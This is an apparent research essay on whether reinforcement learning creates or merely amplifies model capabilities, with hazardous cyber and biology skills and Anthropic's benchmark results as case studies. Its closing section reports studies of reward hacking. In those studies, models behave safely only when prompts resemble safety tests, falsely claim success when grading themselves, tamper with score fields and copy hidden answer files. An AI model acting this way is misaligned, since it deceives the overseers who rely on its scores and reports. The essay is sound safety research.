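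Bansal and colleagues also found that RL straight from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning, rather than RL, causes the narrowing. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from base model to RL and still fell behind their base models at large k. But Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and some of Yue's base models needed more than that to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

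Liu and colleagues similarly explain mid-training as a way of giving later training a better starting point. In their experiments, it helped most with code and mathematics, which are unlike general web text, and mixing specialised text with general text worked better than switching to specialised text alone. Their later stage was supervised fine-tuning, whereas Song and colleagues used RL in their single-run experiment. In that experiment, the mid-training text demonstrated the basic operations of a puzzle, and the RL tasks required new combinations of them. Mixing the stages raised both pass@1 and pass@16.

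### Primitives and paths

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question has no general answer, because what RL can do depends on what the model can do before RL starts. Qu describes this starting ability with two measures.

A model has full-solution support for a problem if it produces at least one complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates this as pass@K, where K is the largest number of attempts the tester can run. Zero successes therefore shows only that correct solutions were too rare to appear in K attempts.

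Primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each necessary step when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the intermediate result. If q₁, …, qₘ are its success rates on the m steps of a solution, then

coverage = min(q₁, …, qₘ)

Qu uses the minimum because a single step that the model can't do blocks the whole solution. A tester can also give the model the first part of a correct solution and see whether it finishes the rest. If this helps a lot, the model probably struggles with planning or combining steps.

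The two measures give three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model knows the steps and sometimes completes the task. RL should make success more frequent, with most of the gain at small k.
- **Composition-limited:** the model knows the steps but almost never puts them together. RL can produce large gains at every k, but only if some attempts succeed during training. Otherwise the model needs worked examples, easier versions of the task or rewards for partial progress.
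- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one necessary step. It needs mid-training, fine-tuning or training on another model's answers before RL can do much.

In a fourth possible result, a model completes the task but fails the tests of the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may be using another method or have memorised the answers, or the step tests may be faulty.

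Qu tested the framework on three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task used two kinds of operation on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applying them in that order turns 81234 into 12348 and then 42348. Each problem used two to four operations, with at least one of each kind.

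Some versions of each model learned only the "move" operation before RL, and others learned both operations. Qu then trained some of them on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined problems. Every version received the same RL, and Qu tested each on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3, pass@1 | Qwen3, pass@64 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@64 | Qwen2.5, pass@1 | Qwen2.5, pass@64 |
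|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Move, 100 examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Move, 300 examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 0.5 → 39.9 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, 100 examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
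| Both, 300 examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Both Qwen models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but they solved no problems that combined the two, either before or after RL. After 100 worked examples, both occasionally succeeded, and RL then raised their success rates to 45% and 31%. When a model was already good, as Qwen3 was after 300 examples, RL mainly improved pass@1.

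Gemma seemed to be an exception, because its score went from zero to nearly half without any examples. Qu found in the training logs that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were similar, a sample of 150 would have about a 64% chance of containing no such problem. A few successes on problems like these, which the test had missed, were apparently enough to get RL started.

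The models that learned only "move" and then saw 300 combined examples still scored about zero when asked to do the other operation on its own, even though they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Someone who tested only each operation separately would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill.

Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage, the second measure, predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. The better predictor was whether the model ever succeeded on the problems used in RL. The boundaries between regimes also depend on thresholds the tester has to choose, and real tasks rarely divide into two known operations.

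Still, the framework explains results that otherwise look contradictory. Yue and colleagues mostly studied tasks that the base models could already solve, while Yuan and colleagues studied longer combinations that their model could rarely solve. The framework also gives mid-training a definite purpose. Qu suggests judging a mid-training mix by how much it lets the model learn during RL, not just by the model's score when mid-training ends.

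### What the regimes would predict for a hazardous skill

Neither Qu nor the other researchers applied these ideas to hazardous skills, so the following is inference.

If RL only amplifies a hazardous skill, most of the danger is already in the base model. A developer could find the skill before RL by giving the base model many attempts. Leaving related tasks out of RL would only keep the skill unreliable. That might protect against a casual user of a hosted model, but it would do little against a skilled group with the parameters, which could run the model many times or do some RL of its own. To prevent the skill, the developer would have to change the training data. Otherwise, it would have to rely on protecting the finished model.

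The composition-limited regime seems the most difficult for safety. The base model would fail the complete hazardous task even after many attempts, so a tester might think it safe. But a few hundred worked examples followed by RL could quickly enable it to succeed, as they did in Qu's toy task. The choice of RL tasks and the worked solutions in the mid-training mix would both matter a great deal. A filter for dangerous facts alone could miss these solutions, because they may teach how to combine familiar steps without containing unusual information.

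Filtering works as intended in the acquisition-limited regime because RL alone can't supply the missing step. Obscure subjects in biology plausibly fall in this regime, as long as the model can't look up the missing facts during RL or after release.

Hacking probably falls mostly in the first two regimes because it shares so many component skills with ordinary programming. That would be consistent with the skill Moonshot's model kept after the company removed cybersecurity material. A single model could be in different regimes for different hazards, or for different steps of the same hazard, so a developer can't answer the question once for the whole model.

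### Why small improvements matter in long tasks

When an agent's task has many steps, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step has to succeed, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model needs no new knowledge to improve this much.

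Measured by pass@k, this change makes a rare success common. With 100 attempts, the less reliable model would complete the 20-step task at least once about 69% of the time. If the task is 40 steps long, the less reliable model succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, so its pass@100 is only 1.3%. The more reliable model succeeds 13% of the time and is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, so the same improvement per step now looks like a new ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. A developer worried about misuse should care more about what an attacker has the resources to do than about whether the skill was already present.

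*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the general point that once a model is fairly reliable, a slight gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. By a simple calculation, a model has an even chance of completing about 3 steps without error at 80% accuracy per step, 13 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Real models don't match these figures exactly, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they can correct mistakes.

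RL may help models most with correcting their mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with RL-trained versions on coding, tool use, database queries and a simple grid game. The RL-trained models completed more tasks at every number of attempts (k) tested. But when a four-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version had to choose the next action in the same situation, the RL-trained version chose better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of game situations.

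After the researchers inserted an error, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The RL-trained model completed 38.5% of coding tasks after these errors, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The RL-trained model's individual actions were mostly ones the base model might also have taken, but it was far more likely to produce a whole successful sequence.

In the 20-step example, suppose the model still gets a step right 80% of the time at first, but notices and repairs three quarters of its errors. Each step then succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95% of the time, so the model again completes the whole task 36% of the time. Repair is possible only if errors are reversible and the model has time to fix them. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of RL shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they allowed few turns. A hazard test that stops an agent early could therefore miss much of what RL has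 added, while an attacker who runs the model privately can let it continue.

Earlier evidence from agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required using the result of one search to choose the next. RL raised the number it could answer from 77 to 81, adding five questions and losing one. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems lowered it to 73. The researchers interpret the gain from RL as an expansion of ability. However, on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the RL-trained model gained three and lost three, so the net gain of four search questions could easily be chance.

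### What would settle the matter

A large developer could answer much of this question by testing for hazardous skill in the base model, after mid-training and after RL, then publishing the scores. It would not need to publish the tasks or the model's answers. Developers already save checkpoints, so the main extra work would be running the tests.

Base models often fail to follow instructions or to use tools in the expected format, and such a failure is only weak evidence that they lack the underlying skill. To give the base model a fair chance, the developer could put examples in its prompt, or fine-tune it briefly on harmless tasks that use the same tools. The developer would also have to allow many turns and hundreds of attempts. If a model fails all 64 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be above 4%. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a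 rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

If the base model matched the finished model when given a few hundred attempts, RL would mainly have made an existing hazardous ability reliable. RL would have added ability that matters in practice if the base model still failed tasks that the finished model usually completed. Scores after mid-training would show how much of the change came from the worked solutions and specialised text used in that stage rather than from RL.

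A second RL run would help even more. The developer could start from the same checkpoint, leave out the environments closest to the hazardous skill and run the same tests at the end. Comparing the two runs would show how much of the skill came from those environments and how much from general practice. Repeating RL at frontier scale would be expensive, but outsiders could try a smaller version with a harmless skill on Olmo 3, whose checkpoints and training data are public.

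## Can hazardous skill be left out of late training?

Moonshot came close to running this comparison at frontier scale, but it changed the pretraining corpus as well as the RL tasks. Most of the other public evidence comes from Anthropic, which changed its approach to cybersecurity training several times in 2025 and 2026 and published test scores for the resulting models. Anthropic didn't design these releases as an experiment, so the models differ in more than their cyber training. For some of them, it isn't clear what that training was.

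### From training the skill to avoiding it

Anthropic deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, for defensive security work. Attackers can use much of the same skill, since both sides start by finding a flaw.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. It was so much better at hacking than earlier models that Anthropic did not make it generally available, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and attributed the skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could leave every hacking task out of RL and still end up with a model it considers too dangerous to release.

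Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, offers a rival explanation. Mythos did involve a large increase in pretraining scale, but Millidge infers from the jump in cybersecurity and software engineering scores that Anthropic ran RL on environments built for those subjects. Hacking suits RL well because the tasks are varied and a program can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. The inference is reasonable, but outsiders can't see the training process to confirm it. The two accounts may also overlap, because an RL task that asks a model to find a serious bug in a large program could count as either ordinary software work or security work. A developer could include thousands of such tasks without explicitly training a model to hack.

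While training Opus 4.7, which came out about a week after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other abilities. The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model beat Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks while its cyber skill stayed about the same. Cyber skill usually rises with general ability, so a flat result is roughly what we would expect if the reduction partly worked. But a modest upgrade might give the same result without any reduction, and outsiders have no normally trained version of Opus 4.7 to compare it with.

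Whatever the reduction achieved, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on most tests, although Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote a working exploit in 1.2% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The share of trials with at least partial progress rose from 35.2% to 68.8%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, the score rose from 73.1% to 78.8%. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 slightly stronger overall, though Opus 4.7 reached a higher grade on a few targets in OSS-Fuzz, a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

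Results were mixed for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also says it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity. The model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in coding and professional work, but its CyberGym score fell from 65.2% to 52.7%, as a developer would hope after leaving out cyber tasks. However, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model found something rose from 31.6% to 54.5%. Anthropic notes that some of the OSS-Fuzz scores come from older agent software, which may explain part of the rise. Refusals might explain part of the CyberGym drop, because Sonnet 5 declined malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but one would expect refusals to lower the OSS-Fuzz score too.

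### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the most informative case. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but that it still improved substantially at them because it became more capable in general. Anthropic found that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

Four tests allow a comparison between Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic ran all of them with its classifier safeguards switched off.

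OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built using software from a Google project of the same name, covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without hints about where to look, then develop it as far as it can through five grades, the highest of which is a full exploit. A "finding" is anything that earns at least the lowest grade.

In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gives the model a collection of known crashes in an old version of the browser, divided into 50 groups, and asks it to turn one into a working exploit. The model therefore skips most of the search for bugs. Each group gets five trials. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual protections, so a success would not be enough to attack an ordinary user.

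ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with more of the normal protections in place. It awards up to 16 points for the stages along the way. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a simulated operation with many stages that depend on one another, on networks with monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

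| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | 38.5% (disputed, possibly 61.5%) | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial progress, of 250 trials | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits, of 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

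Anthropic's system cards imply two different values for the first number in the table, the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found something. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 imply 38.5%, while those for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 imply 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone probably confused the share of successes with the share of failures. The higher figure seems more likely to be right, because Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5, which found something on 54.5% of targets, slightly below Opus 4.8 on this test. If so, Opus 5's improvement at finding flaws was less than half as large as the table's main figure suggests.

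The Firefox results show the difference in exploitation most clearly. Of the trials in which a model made some progress, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%. The difference in OSS-Fuzz exploits is based on much smaller numbers. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty.

The claim that Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cites the partial-progress scores on Firefox, but that test supplies the crashes, so it mostly measures whether the model can pick a promising one and start work on it. On OSS-Fuzz, the scores may be close to a ceiling. Mythos Preview found something on 76.7% of targets, Mythos 5 on 80.0% and the later Mythos 5.1 on 78.7%, although Mythos 5.1 was clearly the best at exploitation. The test doesn't separate these three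 models, so it might not reveal a difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 either.

### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much smaller gap. It ran early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reproduces these findings in the Opus 5 card.

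Opus 5 completed the entire attack on an office network called The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference is too small to show which model is better. None of the models the institute had tested by then could complete the attack on Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On an industrial control network called Cooling Tower, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed the attack.

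These results may differ from Anthropic's because the institute tests a different kind of work. It builds its networks around weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software and configuration errors. A model has to find a series of them and keep track of a long plan, which probably draws more on general agentic skill than on specialised skill in writing difficult exploits. CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also tests long operations, yet Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 13 points. But that result comes from only nine scenarios, and they include monitoring that responds to the model's actions, whereas nobody acts on what the monitoring detects on the institute's networks.

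The institute judges that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it has access to them. So even if Anthropic's approach did withhold some skill at writing exploits, Opus 5 could still help an attacker in some ways.

### Did leaving the tasks out cause the gap?

Anthropic's announcement says that the company avoided cyber tasks and that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 in exploitation, but it does not claim that avoiding those tasks caused the gap. SecurityWeek goes further, reporting that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate outcome.

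The missing tasks can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had training that Opus 5 lacked. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic describes the training data and post-training only in general terms, and it doesn't say there or in the cyber section whether it trained the model on cyber tasks. Anthropic explicitly said that it left such tasks out for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so the lack of a similar statement for Mythos 5 may mean that the model did get cyber training, but this is a guess. If Mythos 5 had no cyber training either, its lead over Opus 5 is not evidence of what leaving the tasks out achieves.

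Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview makes the causal explanation harder to accept. Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 70.8% of Firefox trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and 12 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4. If Anthropic didn't explicitly train either model to hack, something else must account for much of that difference. "Not explicitly trained" and "intentionally avoided" could describe quite different sets of RL tasks. For example, Mythos Preview's ordinary coding tasks may have included a good deal of security-related work that Anthropic then screened out for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

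The best argument that the omission mattered is that Opus 5 isn't weaker than Mythos 5 at everything. It beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on a coding benchmark from Cursor. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. Since Opus 5 matches it at programming but writes far fewer working exploits, Opus 5 may well have had less practice at writing them. The Frontier-Bench comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5, though, because a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over whenever a classifier blocked a request.

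Model size could also explain the gap. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article on the release, lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is a smaller model, although companies don't set prices by size alone. A larger model might be about as good as a smaller one at ordinary programming but better at the hardest exploits, where a single mistake can ruin a long chain of work.

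Biology is a rough check on this idea. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for long, autonomous biology research. The pattern is similar in cybersecurity, where the models are close on some tests and further apart on the most demanding work. The announcement doesn't mention any effort to avoid biology tasks in training. If Opus 5 falls behind in biology without such an effort, at least part of its shortfall in cybersecurity probably has a more general cause.

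Results from another benchmark, ExploitGym, suggest the same thing. It contains 869 known flaws and gives a model either two or six hours to exploit each one. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi observes that Opus 5 does well with two hours but falls behind Mythos 5 when both have six. This could be because Mythos 5 is better at sustaining long pieces of work, or because it has more specialised skill to apply once only the harder flaws remain. The scores warrant some caution because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

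Refusal training may also explain some of the gap. Anthropic switched off its classifiers for these tests but apparently used the released version of Opus 5, with its refusal training intact. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model. ExploitBench gives some evidence against this explanation. Anthropic ran it both normally and with a prompt to keep going whenever the model stopped early. The prompt raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 points and Mythos 5's from 10.44 to 10.75. Stopping early therefore lowered Opus 5's score slightly more, but not enough to explain much of its shortfall in full exploits. However, a model trained to refuse the task might also ignore the prompt, so a version without refusal training would be a better test.

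### What the whole series shows

Comparing individual pairs of models leaves the effect of omitting the skill from late training uncertain, but the full series supports a firmer conclusion. The table includes Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic again describes that model's training and cyber results without mentioning cyber training. The ExploitBench averages come from runs that used the prompt to keep going.

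| Model | Anthropic's account of cyber training | Firefox full exploits | ExploitBench average, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not explicitly trained for the skill | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.7 | Tried to reduce the skill | 1.2% | 3.66 |
| Opus 4.8 | Avoided cyber tasks | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Mythos 5 | Not mentioned | 88.4% | 10.80 |
| Sonnet 5 | No deliberate cyber training | 0% | 4.18 |
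| Opus 5 | Avoided cyber tasks | 52.4% | 10.14 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not mentioned | 98.0% | 12.61 |

Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and their Firefox scores range from 0% to 52.4%. On both Firefox and ExploitBench, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too capable for general release less than four months earlier. Leaving cyber tasks out may slow the growth of hacking skill, but it didn't stop that growth as the models' general ability improved.

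This conclusion relies on Anthropic's description of its own training, and "cyber tasks" may have meant something narrow. Ordinary programming can teach much of the same skill. In one example from the announcement, Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular open-source package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's repair had missed. Someone looking for security flaws does very similar work. A developer could exclude tasks like that from RL too, but the model it sells would then be worse at programming.

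The Opus 5 results also weaken Millidge's argument that the sudden rise in Mythos Preview's cyber scores was a sign of RL on cyber environments. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Opus 5's Firefox score rose from 8.8% to 52.4% without such training. The earlier 20-step example suggests that general gains in reliability can produce a jump like that. Millidge could still be right about Mythos Preview, but the size of its jump is no longer good evidence of RL on cyber environments.

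Anthropic didn't rely on the omission. Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, except that they let anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Classifiers had a much larger measured effect than any change in training. Switching on the default ones cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0% and its Firefox score to zero. However, those scores come from standard tests, and an attacker would try to get around the classifiers.

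### Would biology behave the same way?

Hacking may be unusually hard to leave out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Developers train programming heavily because customers pay for it, so a model gets a lot of closely related practice from RL tasks that have nothing to do with security.

Hazardous biology depends more on specialist knowledge than cybersecurity does, and a model has most of that knowledge before RL starts. Many important results come from laboratory work, where a check can take days or weeks and cost a lot of money. Automatic rewards are therefore scarcer, so developers probably have fewer biology tasks to leave out of RL. Removing them might reduce the hazard less than it would in cybersecurity, because the model would already have more of the hazardous capability. But the effect might also last longer, because practice at software would not restore missing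 ability in virology as easily as it restores hacking skill.

Some biology, however, is done entirely on a computer, and a program can score it. One of Anthropic's tests, built with the company Dyno Therapeutics, has a model analyse and design RNA sequences and compares its results with those of 57 human specialists. Any task that a program can score could also become an RL environment. As developers build more of these environments for drug discovery, biology could come to resemble cybersecurity, with many useful training tasks that require skills close to the hazardous ones.

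General improvements already carry over to the life sciences to some extent. Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's organic chemistry test, which includes working out molecular structures from measurements, and 7.7 points higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Anthropic doesn't report how much biology or chemistry the model's RL included, so these gains could come from practice in those subjects as well as from better reasoning. They therefore can't show what would happen if a developer left those subjects out.

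The answer may also depend on which biological risk a developer has in mind. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached only the lower threshold. Help with known weapons probably depends heavily on knowledge, so the corpus filters discussed earlier would be a more direct safeguard than changing the RL tasks.

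To replace a rare expert, a model would need sustained judgement over a long project as well as knowledge. Anthropic expects models to pose their most substantial biological risks through long, autonomous research, and Opus 5 still has important limitations in such work. Developers use tasks from every subject to train models to plan, check results and recover from mistakes. Leaving out biology tasks would do little to limit these skills, so general RL may push a model towards the higher threshold in particular.

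Anthropic treated cyber and biology differently for Opus 5. It avoided cyber tasks and used fairly strict cyber classifiers. In biology, it kept safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, promoted Opus 5 as its most capable generally available model for scientific research, and began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A developer that left out biology tasks would give up some of that usefulness to scientists, and nobody can yet estimate from the Claude results how much doing so would reduce risk.

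### An experiment on one base model

The best test would be the pair of RL runs suggested earlier, which start from the same checkpoint and differ only in whether they include the hazardous tasks. In the run without them, the developer should replace the cyber environments with ordinary software tasks of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise, the model would get less practice overall, and a lower score might reflect that rather than the lack of cyber training.

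The developer would also need to publish what it counted as a cyber task. A third version could leave out searching for serious bugs as well as exploiting them. If only this version were much worse at hacking, a narrow exclusion like the one Anthropic may have used would have little value. Scores on everyday programming would show how much the wider exclusion reduces the model's usefulness.

The developer should run the hazard tests on all the versions before any of them has had refusal training. The tests also need enough trials. With 250 Firefox trials per version and success rates near one half, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance. Full exploits on OSS-Fuzz are too rare to be the main measure. RL runs also vary, so the developer should ideally repeat each one.

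If the version without cyber tasks did much worse, the next step would be to train it briefly on those tasks with RL. If it caught up after a few hundred steps, leaving the tasks out would do little to stop anyone who had the parameters. The same design would work for biology, with harmless computational tasks as a stand-in, and would show whether the missing skill really is harder to rebuild there.

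Anthropic could run a cheaper version without training a new frontier model from an early checkpoint. It says Opus 5 had no cyber tasks in training, so it could make a private copy of that model, run a limited amount of RL on cyber environments and repeat the tests. If the copy quickly reached Mythos 5's level at exploitation, lack of practice probably held Opus 5 back. If it improved only slightly, even after enough training for its scores to level off, size or some other difference between the two models would be the more likely explanation.

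## New ways for hazardous capability to appear after pretraining

A model can gain hazardous skills during RL even when hazardous tasks are left out, because RL can combine skills the model already has, and practice at ordinary programming carries over to hacking. Later training can also produce hazardous skills in several other ways. Researchers have measured some of these in large models, but the case for others still rests mostly on argument.

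### Different checkpoints under one name

A government tester may examine one checkpoint of a model while customers get a later one under the same name. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested twice in spring 2026.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack on The Last Ones, the simulated office network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete the attack on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network.

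AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

A larger token budget in testing can produce the same kind of rise. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found gains of up to 59% when the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds of Mythos Preview tests, so the budget doesn't explain the difference between them.

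Chance might explain part of the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time on The Last Ones. On Cooling Tower, it would do so about 11% of the time, assuming ten attempts in April as well.

Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the newer one was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index draws on many other tests but includes some of AISI's results, so it isn't a fully independent check. Further training is the most likely explanation for the gap between the two checkpoints,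 although AISI doesn't say what training separated them.

Mythos Preview did not improve after its launch. Epoch AI explains that the older version in these results was an internal checkpoint and that Anthropic gave the stronger one to its partners on 7 April. The partners therefore had the stronger model for about a month before AISI published scores for it.

Scores can also vary between checkpoints that are close together in training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports results from two RL runs on a coding test with 19 cases. Some checkpoints passed as few as 14, and others passed at least 18. Part of this variation is probably noise because the test is so small. The developers released the top-scoring checkpoint from each run, which is sensible for a coding model. But if hacking skill rises and falls with coding skill, this method would also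 tend to select one of the more dangerous checkpoints.

### Loopholes in RL environments

RL rewards whatever the scoring program accepts, even if the developer wanted something else. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research presented *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*. The team built four training games and put a loophole in each one:

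- **Conditional compliance:** harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely when the style resembled a safety test, and unsafely otherwise.
- **Self-grading:** models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct. Because audits were rare, models learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
- **A poor measure of quality:** the reward for a summary depended on word overlap. Models learned to copy text, which raised the score without making the summary better.
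- **Reward tampering:** models submitted code in a format that exposed the field holding their score. They learned to change the score instead of solving the problem.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models came across the exploit by chance in the first two games, and the reward then made it common. The measure of summary quality rewarded copying from the start. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the exploit spread, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

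IBM's article describes the exploits as general skills that carry over broadly to new tasks. The paper's abstract claims only that they "can transfer in structured but limited ways", which is the safer claim to rely on. The team also found that some exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through RL than when it had learned them by imitating another model.

In the games, RL taught models to use loopholes that researchers had planted. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) looked for similar behaviour in more realistic work, such as processing data and analysing logs. Each task had an honest solution and a possible shortcut. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers, which the task description hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers.

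Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. V3, whose post-training relied mainly on example answers, used an exploit 0.6% of the time, while the RL-trained R1-Zero used one 13.9% of the time. The study was designed to give each model 180 tasks, counting each task in a chain separately, so these rates would correspond to 1 exploit for V3 and 25 for R1-Zero. The difference is large, but the models' post-training differed in more than RL. RL also doesn't necessarily lead a model to use exploits, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 used none and Anthropic presumably gave it plenty of RL.

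Developers can also repair the environments. When Thaman made the shortcuts harder to reach, the exploit rate fell by 87.7% and the models completed as many tasks as before.

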